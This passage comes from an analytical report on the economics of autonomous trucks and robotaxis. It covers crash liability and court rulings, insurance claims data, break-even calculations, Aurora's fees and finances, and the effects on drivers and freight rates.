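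ATRI also found that accusations of improper hiring or training raised the expected award by 272%, of gross negligence by 193% and of speeding by 56%. Accusations of failing to yield were associated with wins for the defence. Juries seem to punish a company that ignored a known danger more heavily than a driver who made a mistake.

Automation removes some of the most expensive accusations, such as that the driver was on drugs, asleep or using a phone. But the company chose to release the software, so a plaintiff can present almost any software error as a company failure. Moore expects plaintiffs to argue that a developer should have run more tests. Launching before the safety case was complete would be the nearest equivalent to hiring an unqualified driver.

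Detailed recordings could settle disputes about what happened in a crash, as the Houston start-up Bot Auto argues for its own trucks, but they help whichever side is right. In a case like TuSimple's, where the truck obeyed a command that was two and a half minutes old, they would be the plaintiff's best evidence.

### What happens on appeal

In June 2025, the Texas Supreme Court threw out the best-known award against a carrier. The case arose from a crash on December 30, 2014, when a pickup lost control on an icy interstate near Odessa, Texas, crossed a 42-foot median and hit a truck belonging to Werner, the carrier Aurora now hauls for. The crash killed one person in the pickup and severely injured three others. The jury awarded $92 million plus interest, and the judgment had grown to $116 million by the time of the ruling, as Casady (2025) reported in *SCOTX Wipes Out $116M Judgment Against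 Werner in Fatal Crash Case*.

The Texas Supreme Court held that a defendant's negligence has to be a substantial factor in causing the injury. It isn't enough that the crash would not have happened if the truck had been somewhere else. According to Cozen O'Connor's *Texas Supreme Court Narrows Employer Liability and Explains Standard for Proximate Cause* (2025), an employer also can't be liable for poor training or supervision if its driver's conduct wasn't a substantial factor in the injury. The ruling should help companies running driverless trucks in Texas, because other drivers will start many of their trucks' crashes. Courts in other states don't have to follow it.

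In September 2024, a St Louis jury ordered the trailer maker Wabash to pay $462 million over a 2019 crash in which a car ran under the back of a trailer and two people died. The judge later cut the award to about $119.5 million.

Defendants therefore end up paying less than the headline verdicts. But Werner did not win its appeal until 11 years after the crash, and a start-up with a $100 million judgment against it might not find investors willing to wait that long. Many defendants settle to avoid that wait. In ATRI's data, settlements were lower than verdicts in cases worth $5 million or more, and higher in cases worth less than $1 million.

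### Who is liable when software drives

After an ordinary truck crash, the injured person usually sues the driver and the carrier, which is responsible for what its employee does at work. The injured person has to show that someone was careless. Without a driver, the main question becomes whether the software was defective under product liability law. In many states, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care.

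| Likely accusation | Who answers if Aurora hauls the load | Who answers if a carrier bought the truck |
|---|---|---|
| The software drove badly | Aurora | Aurora, and probably the carrier too |
| Remote staff gave bad advice | Aurora | Aurora |
| Worn brakes or a badly loaded trailer | Aurora, perhaps with the shipper | The carrier, perhaps with the shipper |
| The backup steering failed | The truck maker and Aurora | The truck maker, and probably the carrier |

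The table shows the likely starting points, because state laws differ and few courts have dealt with a driverless truck crash. Plaintiffs will usually sue every company that can pay.

Truck makers already face large liability claims. FreightWaves reports a $160 million product liability judgment against Daimler Truck North America in Alabama in 2024. Fear of such claims may help explain why Paccar wanted an observer in the cab. Carmakers are also at risk. In 2025, a Florida jury reached a nine-figure verdict against Tesla after a crash in which a driver relied on Autopilot. According to Actuarial Review's *Autonomous vehicles hit bumps in the road*, the jury found that Tesla's marketing had given the inattentive driver a false sense of security.

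Contracts can move the cost between companies. A developer can promise to reimburse the carrier for crashes that its software causes, but an injured person can still sue the carrier. When Aurora hauls freight itself, it is both developer and carrier, so there is little cost to divide. According to Medici List, a third-party summary of Aurora's filings, the partner is responsible for insurance under driver-as-a-service, but it's unclear from the summary who ultimately pays for a software error.

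That clause is worth a lot of money to a carrier. If Aurora took on the full 16.6 cents a mile that a large fleet pays, that would take about a fifth of its planned 85-cent fee. If it took on none, the carrier would be paying for the mistakes of a driving system it can't train or replace. Carriers should settle this before comparing the fee with a driver's wage. Insurers will also want to know the answer, since Aurora reports interest in thousands of trucks under this model.

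Ordinary policies are poorly suited to these cases. Moore points out that a motor policy pays out after an "accident", and an insurer could argue that a crash was not an accident because the software worked as intended. A product liability policy usually has one limit for the whole year, so a few early crashes could exhaust it. Apollo therefore sells a single policy that combines motor and product liability cover, which spares the victim and the operator a dispute between insurers.

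### What the claims record shows

Swiss Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), has worked with Waymo on two studies comparing liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers of private cars insured in the same ZIP codes. Claims are a useful measure because people file them more often and more consistently than they report crashes to the police.

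The 2023 study compared Waymo with a human baseline drawn from more than 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles (Carrier Management, 2023). In 3.8 million driverless miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than the baseline and no injury claims. The 100% reduction in injury claims is less impressive than it sounds, because human drivers would have had only about four over that distance.

The later study covers 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The middle column below is calculated from the published reductions, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

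| Claims | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | about 75 | 88% | 77–95% |
| Injury | 2 | about 25 | 92% | 71–99% |

Waymo also beat drivers of the newest cars, which have automatic braking and similar aids, by 86% and 90%. Moore told William Blair that Apollo's own data support a reduction in collisions of up to 90%. Apollo sells this insurance, and the Swiss Re studies have Waymo employees among their authors, so neither source is independent. Still, an insurer loses money if it exaggerates a customer's safety, so this evidence is better than a developer's marketing.

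The studies count claims without measuring their size, and injury claims can take years to settle. Moore believes robotaxi injuries are less severe but says severity is the harder part to model.

The counts can be used to estimate roughly what it costs to insure a robotaxi. If an injury claim costs $30,000 on average and a property claim $6,000, close to recent US averages for private cars, human drivers in these cities would cost insurers 4.8 cents a mile and Waymo 0.45 cents. If expenses and profit take 35% of the premium, the premiums would be 7.4 cents a mile for human drivers and 0.7 cents for Waymo. The difference is about $4,200 a year for a robotaxi that drives 63,000 miles. Waymo probably saves less than that, because plaintiffs will ask Alphabet for more than they would ask an ordinary driver.

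No comparable claims study exists for driverless trucks, but insurers do cover them. The broker Marsh arranged a programme for Bot Auto with an insurer rated A for financial strength, according to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto partners with Marsh for custom autonomous truck fleet insurance*. It includes liability, property and cargo cover, plus a separate cyber policy. Neither company disclosed the price or the limits, so outsiders can't tell whether Bot Auto pays more or less than an ordinary carrier. The price for a handful of trucks is also a poor guide to the price for 200.

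### What to assume for the reference truck

ATRI's insurance figures leave out damage to the truck itself, which matters because the kit makes the truck more expensive. Assuming cover for this damage costs 3% of the vehicle's value each year, a $150,000 kit adds $4,500 a year, or 5.2 cents a mile at the reference mileage and 2.3 cents at 200,000 miles a year.

| | First years | After a long, good record |
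|---|---|---|
| Liability, compared with a human driver | +2 cents | −8.3 cents |
| Cover for the kit | +2.3 to +5.2 cents | +1.1 to +2.6 cents |
| **Change in cost per mile, $I$** | **+4 to +7 cents** | **−6 to −7 cents** |

The first column uses the 12-cent premium from the worked example. The second assumes that the software halves the large fleet's 16.6 cents and that the kit costs $75,000. It also assumes that insurers pass on the savings and that awards don't grow faster than crashes fall. An investor should use the first column until insurers quote a lower premium.

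### What the operator doesn't pay

Crashes involving large trucks cost society about 39 cents a mile, more than twice what even the largest fleets pay. Part of the gap is because other drivers' insurers pay for many of these crashes. Some victims are also never fully compensated, especially when a small carrier has only the minimum cover of $750,000.

The gap reduces the financial reward for safety. Suppose a better sensor costs 5 cents a mile and prevents a fifth of the harm from truck crashes. Society gains 7.8 cents a mile, but a large fleet saves at most 3.3 cents, so it would not buy the sensor on cost alone. A developer that could lose its permits after one bad crash has more reason to buy it than the insurance savings alone would provide.

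## Calculating when automation pays

A driverless truck with today's $150,000 kit saves only about $5,000 a year on a 500-mile route if it drives the same 85,991 miles as an ordinary truck. At 200,000 miles a year it saves about $73,000. A robotaxi saves roughly $10,000 a year, and a private owner about breaks even. These figures leave out the developer's fixed costs, which far exceed the savings while fleets are small.

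### The break-even formula

The saving per mile, $S$, is the cost of a mile with a driver minus the cost of a mile without one:

$$S = D + F\left(\frac{1}{M_0}-\frac{1}{M_1}\right) - \frac{K}{M_1} - R - I - \frac{G}{N\,M_1}$$

- $D$ is the driver's cost, $1.028 a mile for the average US truck.
- $F$ is the part of the tractor's yearly cost that depends on time rather than distance. Half of the total, or about $12,200, is a reasonable figure.
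- $M_0$ and $M_1$ are the yearly miles with and without a driver. The second term is the gain from spreading $F$ over more miles.
- $K$ is the kit's yearly cost, here its price divided by five years.
- $R$ is the cost of running with nobody in the cab: 55 cents a mile on a 500-mile route and 32 cents on a 1,000-mile route.
- $I$ is the change in insurance and liability cost, an increase of 4 to 7 cents a mile in the first years.
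- $G$ is what the developer spends each year on engineers and offices, and $N$ is the number of vehicles that share that cost.

Payback is the kit's price, $P$, divided by the yearly saving before the kit and the developer's fixed costs:

$$\text{Payback in years} = \frac{P}{M_1\left[D + F\left(\frac{1}{M_0}-\frac{1}{M_1}\right) - R - I\right]}$$

The table leaves out $G$. The trucks drive a 500-mile route, and local drivers take the trailers to and from customers. Figures are in cents per mile driven unless marked otherwise.

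| | Truck, $150,000 kit, 85,991 miles | Truck, $150,000 kit, 200,000 miles | Truck, $40,000 kit, 200,000 miles | Robotaxi, 63,000 miles | Private car, 12,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour or time saved | 103 | 103 | 103 | 65 | 36 |
| Ordinary vehicle costs | 0 | +8 | +8 | −6 | 0 |
| Running without a driver | −55 | −55 | −55 | −21 | −4 |
| Insurance and liability | −7 | −4 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
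| **Saving before the kit** | **41** | **52** | **53** | **38** | **32** |
| Kit | −35 | −15 | −4 | −23 | −33 |
| **Saving after the kit** | **6** | **37** | **49** | **15** | **−1** |
| Saving per year | $4,900 | $73,200 | $98,600 | $9,600 | −$150 |
| Payback | 4.3 years | 1.5 years | 5 months | 3 years | 5.2 years |

On a 1,000-mile route each truck saves another 23 cents a mile, which raises the three yearly savings to about $25,000, $119,000 and $145,000.

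Raising a truck's mileage from 85,991 to 200,000 miles adds 31 cents a mile to the saving. Cutting the kit's price by nearly three-quarters then adds only 13 cents more. Finding enough freight therefore matters more to buyers of driverless trucks than getting a cheaper kit.

Waymo's cars carry passengers for a smaller share of their miles than human drivers do, so each robotaxi mile replaces only 0.73 miles of human driving. That cuts the labour saved per robotaxi mile from 89 cents to 65. The extra empty miles also cost slightly more than the robotaxi saves by spreading the price of its van over more distance. The kit's price of $72,000 is Morgan Stanley's $125,000 estimate minus the van and the tariff.

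The robotaxi's saving depends heavily on the assumptions. If a ride-hailing driver's labour costs 56 cents a mile, the lower estimate, the saving becomes a loss of about $5,500 a year. If the installed kit really costs $20,000, the saving doubles to about $20,000. Cutting empty miles from 47.9% back to the previous quarter's 41.1% would by itself raise the saving to about $18,700.

Insurance could matter even more. The table assumes that insurance costs don't change, although Waymo's claims record suggests that its premiums should fall. *Global AVs*, a Goldman Sachs research report (Chang, Sheridan and colleagues, 2026), assumes that robotaxis cost more to insure than human-driven ride-hailing cars in 2025. Goldman Sachs put insurance at roughly 50 cents a mile in 2025, falling to 23 cents by 2040, according to Autobody News' *Goldman Sachs*. If a robotaxi operator paid 50 cents and a human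 driver 19, the robotaxi would lose about 16 cents a mile.

Over five years, the value of the time a private owner saves almost covers the cost of a $20,000 kit and remote assistance. If the owner keeps the car for ten years, the net gain is about $1,850 a year. Carmakers may instead charge a subscription, which Chang and colleagues model at $25 to $200 a month. At $200, the owner would net nearly $2,000 a year if the price also covered the hardware and assistance.

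Robotaxis are currently too expensive to replace most private cars. Goldman Sachs puts the cost of owning a car at 77 cents to $1.00 a mile and the cost of ride-hailing at more than $2. For someone traveling 12,000 miles a year, owning a car would cost about $11,000 and ride-hailing more than $24,000.

### The shortest year and the shortest route

Setting $S$ to zero and solving for $M_1$ gives the break-even mileage. With today's kit, that is about 78,000 miles a year on the 500-mile route and 56,000 on the 1,000-mile route. A buyer who borrows the $150,000 at 8% needs about 90,000 miles on the shorter route, slightly more than the average truck drives. A $40,000 kit lowers the threshold to about 36,000.

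Inspection, terminal space and local drivers cost about $237 per load. On a 100-mile trip that is $2.37 a mile, more than twice the driver's cost. A truck with today's equipment breaks even at about 450 miles per trip if it drives 85,991 miles a year, and at about 280 if it drives 200,000.

If the truck can drive from dock to dock without local drivers, those distances fall to about 165 and 105 miles. For trucks that run between hubs, McKinsey similarly expects that fleets are unlikely to profit on routes under 100 miles, because of the detour to the hub, the inspection, the trailer swap and the local driving.

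The same calculations can be used to check the 25% and 40% discounts for driverless miles that the study of Ryder's transfer hubs assumed. If local driving is left out, as it was when that study set the discount, today's kit gives a discount of 28% to 32% at 200,000 miles a year, but only 15% to 19% at ordinary mileage. Even a $40,000 kit doesn't reach 40%.

### Which change removes the saving first

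The next table changes one input at a time on the 500-mile route and shows the saving that remains, in cents per mile.

| Change | Truck at 200,000 miles | Truck at 85,991 miles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 6 |
| Buyer borrows for the kit at 8% | 33 | −3 |
| Total cost of risk is double a human-driven truck's | 22 | −9 |
| Kit costs $300,000 | 19 | −34 |
| Truck drives half as many miles | 13 | −49 |
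| Observer rides on every trip | −66 | −97 |
| 200-truck fleet pays a $100 million award itself | −213 | −576 |

Paying an observer to ride along is the most likely reason automation would lose money. The busy truck's saving disappears if an observer is on board for just 36% of its miles. An uninsured crash award would cause a larger loss in the year it occurred, but a fleet of 200 trucks should very rarely face one. Paying it would take almost seven years of the fleet's combined savings. Insurance replaces that risk with a cost of perhaps 5 cents a mile, which the busy fleet can afford.

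At ordinary mileage, almost any setback makes automation lose money. At 200,000 miles a year, automation still saves money if the kit price doubles, mileage halves or risk costs double, though probably not if all three happen at once.

For the busy truck, risk costs could rise from the 16.6 cents a mile that a large fleet pays to about 55 cents, or 3.3 times as much, before they used up the wage saving. On a 1,000-mile route, they could rise to 4.7 times as much, but for the truck at ordinary mileage the limit is only 1.5 times.

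Uncertainty about insurance prices is therefore a weak reason, on its own, to reject driverless trucks. A stronger reason is that regulators may ground the whole fleet after one crash, and the trucks save no money while they are parked.

### The developer's fixed costs

Aurora's *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives the quarter's spending, without stock-based pay, as $164 million on research and development and $37 million on sales and administration. That is about $804 million a year. Here is what it adds to each mile if every truck drives 200,000 miles a year:

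| Trucks in the fleet | Fixed cost per mile |
|---|---|
| 200 | $20.10 |
| 1,000 | $4.02 |
| 10,000 | 40 cents |
| 20,000 | 20 cents |

On the 500-mile route, where each truck saves 37 cents a mile, Aurora would need about 11,000 trucks to cover its current spending. On the 1,000-mile route it would need about 6,700. These counts hold only if Aurora keeps the whole saving, which would leave customers no reason to switch. Chang and colleagues expect about 24,000 driverless heavy trucks in the United States from all developers in 2030, and 161,000 in 2035.

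Aurora aims to reach positive free cash flow in 2028, according to Quartr. Chang and colleagues assume that Aurora's fleet will exceed 1,000 trucks from that year on. At 85 cents a mile, 1,000 trucks each driving 200,000 miles a year would bring in $170 million, about a fifth of Aurora's current annual spending. Aurora can meet its target only with a much larger fleet or much lower spending.

Aurora's latest revenue forecast doesn't close the gap. In October 2026 the company forecast 2027 revenue 150% above its late-2026 level, according to FleetOwner. That would be $200 million, based on the $80 million annual rate Aurora expects by New Year.

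Aurora had nearly $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and was using $190 million to $220 million a quarter. At that rate the money would last until about the end of 2027, so the company will probably have to raise more before it breaks even. It raised $215 million by selling shares in the second quarter.

### What a carrier gains from the fee

In the transcript *Aurora Innovation at Canaccord Genuity Conference* (2025), Aurora's finance chief, David Maday, explained that a carrier using driver-as-a-service buys only the truck, and that its fee covers the hardware, software and data services. Aurora will pay its supplier, Aumovio (then part of Continental), a per-mile charge for the hardware kit, which includes financing, service and warranty. If a truck drives few miles, much of the loss on its kit therefore falls on Aumovio.

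Maday put the fee at 65 to 85 cents a mile. By July 2026 Aurora's target was above 85 cents, so the expected price has risen. The table shows what an 85-cent fee leaves for a carrier whose truck drives 200,000 miles a year, assuming the fee includes remote assistance and the carrier pays for everything else.

| Route | Carrier's gain per mile | Highest fee at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 500 miles, local drivers at both ends | −25 cents | 60 cents |
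| 500 miles, dock to dock | +5 cents | 90 cents |
| 1,000 miles, local drivers at both ends | −2 cents | 83 cents |
| 1,000 miles, dock to dock | +13 cents | 98 cents |

A carrier that pays the 85-cent fee instead of about $1 for a driver can save 15 to 18 cents, but it saves nothing if it still has to pay local drivers. This explains why Aurora is prioritizing deliveries straight to and from customers' sites with its new trucks.

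Maday also claimed that Aurora's trucks use at least 15% less fuel. That would add about 7 cents a mile to every row, enough to make the 1,000-mile route with local drivers profitable. A carrier should measure the saving on its own routes before relying on it.

### Published costs and prices

The published figures for driverless trucks measure different things:

| Figure | Per mile | What it is |
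|---|---|---|
| Average US truck with a driver, 2025 | $2.336 | Survey of carriers' costs |
| Goldman Sachs, driverless truck, 2025 | $8.56 | Estimated cost without corporate operating expenses |
| Goldman Sachs, driverless truck, 2035 | $2.03 | Forecast on the same basis |
| Goldman Sachs, truck with a driver | $2.55 in 2025, $2.84 in 2035 | Estimate and forecast on the same basis |
| Bot Auto, one run in 2026 | $1.89 | Company's cost for a 230-mile trip |
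| Aurora, transportation-as-a-service | more than $2 | Target price for moving the load |
| Aurora, driver-as-a-service | more than 85 cents | Target price for the driving system alone |

Goldman Sachs puts the cost of a driverless truck at $8.56 per mile, which Axios rounded to the widely quoted $8.60. Axios compared it with an average of $2.26 for a truck with a driver, but the proper comparison is with Goldman's own figure of $2.55. Goldman expects driverless trucks to become cheaper than trucks with drivers in 2028, so their cost would have to fall by about 70% in three years.

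Such a fall is possible, because much of the present cost comes from small fleets and low mileage. On the assumptions used here, a busy truck with today's kit costs about $1.97 a mile on the 500-mile route. Aurora's accounts show how far it still had to go in mid-2026. Its cost of revenue in the second quarter was $7 million, without stock-based pay, against revenue of $2 million. If customers paid about $2 a mile, each mile cost about $7. (Some of those loads had a person at the wheel.)

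Goldman Sachs has also raised its estimate of the 2025 cost by 39%, from $6.15. Chang and colleagues expect the cost of supplying the driving system alone to exceed $1 a mile in 2027. If they are right, an 85-cent fee would lose money in its first year.

Bot Auto's chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, told Axios that a run between Houston and Dallas costs $1.89 a mile, with revenue equivalent to $2.70 a mile. With the assumptions used here, a truck driving 200,000 miles a year on that route, with no local drivers, costs $1.88 a mile. Hou's figure is plausible, but the close match is partly luck, and Axios doesn't report how many miles a year Bot Auto assumed when it spread the cost of the truck and kit.

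The cost of a single loaded run also leaves out the trip back. If the truck returned empty at the same cost, each loaded mile would cost $3.78, and Bot Auto would lose money at $2.70. BCG's *Measuring What Matters* proposes a standard definition intended to cover all relevant operating costs. Until developers publish figures that way, buyers should ask for a full year's cost, including empty miles.

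Both of Aurora's figures are prices it hopes to charge, and they don't directly measure its costs. 中财网 first reported them with Aurora's second-quarter results. At $2 a mile, the busy truck on the 500-mile route would earn Aurora about 3 cents a mile before fixed costs, and empty miles would turn that into a loss. On the 1,000-mile route, it would earn about 26 cents a mile. Aurora describes cheaper hardware as a way to break even on gross margin, which is revenue minus the direct cost of the service.

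**Robotaxis.** Goldman Sachs' *partially autonomous cars forecast to comprise 10 percent of new vehicle sales* predicted that a robotaxi's cost per mile would fall from $3.13 to less than $1 by 2030. Goldman now expects this by 2035, partly because its newer model accounts better for empty miles.

The new model may still overstate the cost of remote workers. Goldman assumes one worker for every six vehicles today, which costs 33 cents a mile at $40 an hour and 20 mph. Waymo has disclosed about 70 assistants on shift for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. At the same wage and speed, that would cost under 5 cents a mile if all the cars were on the road at once, though they are not.

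### Why robotaxis grew first

The truck's saving in the first table is several times the robotaxi's, but it depends on driving 200,000 miles a year. Aurora's driverless trucks have averaged somewhere between 45,000 and 91,000 miles a year. At those mileages, the result with today's kit ranges from a loss of 44 cents a mile to a gain of 9 cents. The robotaxi's saving depends on 63,000 miles a year, which Waymo's cars already drive.

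Waymo also had an advantage in production volume. Truck developers need large orders to make their kits cheap, but carriers may not place those orders until the kits are cheap.

Trucks need more evidence before launch because of their speed, the severity of their crashes and the difficulty of stopping them safely. Truck developers also have fewer paying miles from which to collect that evidence.

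Trucking and robotaxi customers also differ. A carrier compares costs to the cent and needs the truck every day. Maday told investors that a truck limited to dry daytime driving can't become an integral part of a customer's business. A passenger can book a human driver when a robotaxi isn't available.

Passengers also value things other than a low price. In a 2026 survey cited by Chang and colleagues, 45% of riders named price among the biggest problems with ride-hailing, but 29% complained about drivers cancelling and 20% wanted more driverless cars. Waymo had about 30% of the San Francisco market 20 months after its full launch, although its waits are often longer.

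Self-driving trucks could still expand faster than robotaxis later. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, argues that robotaxis need new depots while trucks can use existing truck stops. Aurora is testing this by having truck-stop staff refuel trucks that drive themselves to the pump. If it works, adding a truck route will need less investment than launching robotaxis in a new city.

### Truck makers and unions that want drivers kept

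Paccar's decision to keep drivers in its autonomous trucks makes sense for the company, because it would share the liability for a crash while the developer collects the per-mile fee. Maday attributed the disagreement to different views of risk and said that observers had never needed to intervene in Aurora's first 20,000 driverless miles, but that distance is far too short to settle the question.

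McKinsey points out that lower levels of automation, which keep a driver in the truck, could still pay by allowing longer shifts and removing the second driver from trucks that carry two, especially in China. In the United States, regulators would first have to relax the 11-hour driving limit, and the gain would apply only to routes that now need two people.

Unions argue that the technology will destroy jobs and isn't ready. The job losses depend partly on how quickly automation happens. Chang and colleagues put the annual pay of US heavy-truck drivers at $128 billion, but expect automation to reduce new hiring more than it causes dismissals, because they see a driver shortage. Bob Costello, chief economist of the American Trucking Associations, has said there is currently no big US shortage, in remarks reposted by Human Progress. Without a shortage, existing drivers are more likely to lose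 their jobs.

A national forecast of gradual change is little comfort to drivers whose routes are among the first to go driverless. Unions' safety concerns about driverless trucks are reasonable because the trucks' record is still short.

### Which work should pay first

Automation pays first on long highway routes in warm states, which spread the cost of each load over many miles and seldom close for snow. The best fit is Fort Worth to Phoenix, at about 1,000 miles. Dallas to Laredo, roughly 430 miles, is one of the busiest corridors in Texas, and Aurora signed two customers for it in 2026. At that distance, automation pays only if the trucks stay busy or deliver directly.

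Losing three months to winter would cut a truck's annual mileage from 200,000 to 150,000 and its saving from 37 cents a mile to 29. The larger problem is that a northern carrier would have to find drivers for those months.

Automation can pay on repeated short hauls over private or lightly used roads, even though they fall below the break-even distance for highway freight. The truck shuttles between the same two sites, so it needs no local drivers. It also travels more slowly, which raises the labour savings to about $1.37 a mile at 30 mph. Chang and colleagues note that mines are also less heavily regulated than public roads.

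Sand hauling in West Texas offers some of these advantages on a public highway. Aurora now runs trucks with nobody at the wheel for Detmar Logistics on Interstate 20, between Midland and a mine at Monahans. Kodiak, whose sand trucks work off the interstates, is prioritizing highway work in its next stage, FleetOwner reports.

Routes that cross many states should follow as driverless trucks become legal in more places. Aurora counts 40 states that allow them, explicitly or by not forbidding them. In May 2026 a House committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, which includes a national framework for driverless trucks. City deliveries and short regional trips with several stops should come last, because drivers on those routes spend most of their paid time on work the software doesn't do.

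### How falling freight rates share the gain

As long as driverless trucks are rare, human-driven trucks set the price of freight. An operator whose costs are 37 cents a mile lower can charge nearly the same rate and keep most of the difference. Once driverless trucks can carry most of the freight on a route, their operators compete with one another and the rate falls towards their costs. The gain then passes to shippers, and from them to shoppers.

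If rates on a route fall by 20 cents a mile, a driverless truck covering 200,000 miles a year loses $40,000 of annual revenue, and the payback period on today's kit lengthens from 1.5 years to 2.4. A human-driven truck covering 85,991 miles a year loses about $17,200 and has no cost savings to offset the loss. Its owner has to cut the driver's pay, move to another route or stop running the truck.

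Early buyers also compete with later ones. A rival that pays $40,000 for its kit can charge 13 cents a mile less than a carrier still paying for a $150,000 kit. An investor should therefore count on today's freight rates for only a few years, which favours routes that pay back in under two years over those that take five.

Developers will also have to share the gain. Chang and colleagues expect the price of the driving system to fall between 2027 and 2035 as competitors enter. A carrier that signs a long contract at 85 cents a mile could later pay more than its rivals, so it should ask for a price that falls with the market.

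For consumers, the gain is widespread but small. An industry report summarised by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International forecasts that a fast rollout would be worth $9 billion a year to US households by 2035, or roughly $70 for each of about 130 million households. The losses fall on far fewer people, and a long-distance driver whose route is automated could lose a year's pay.
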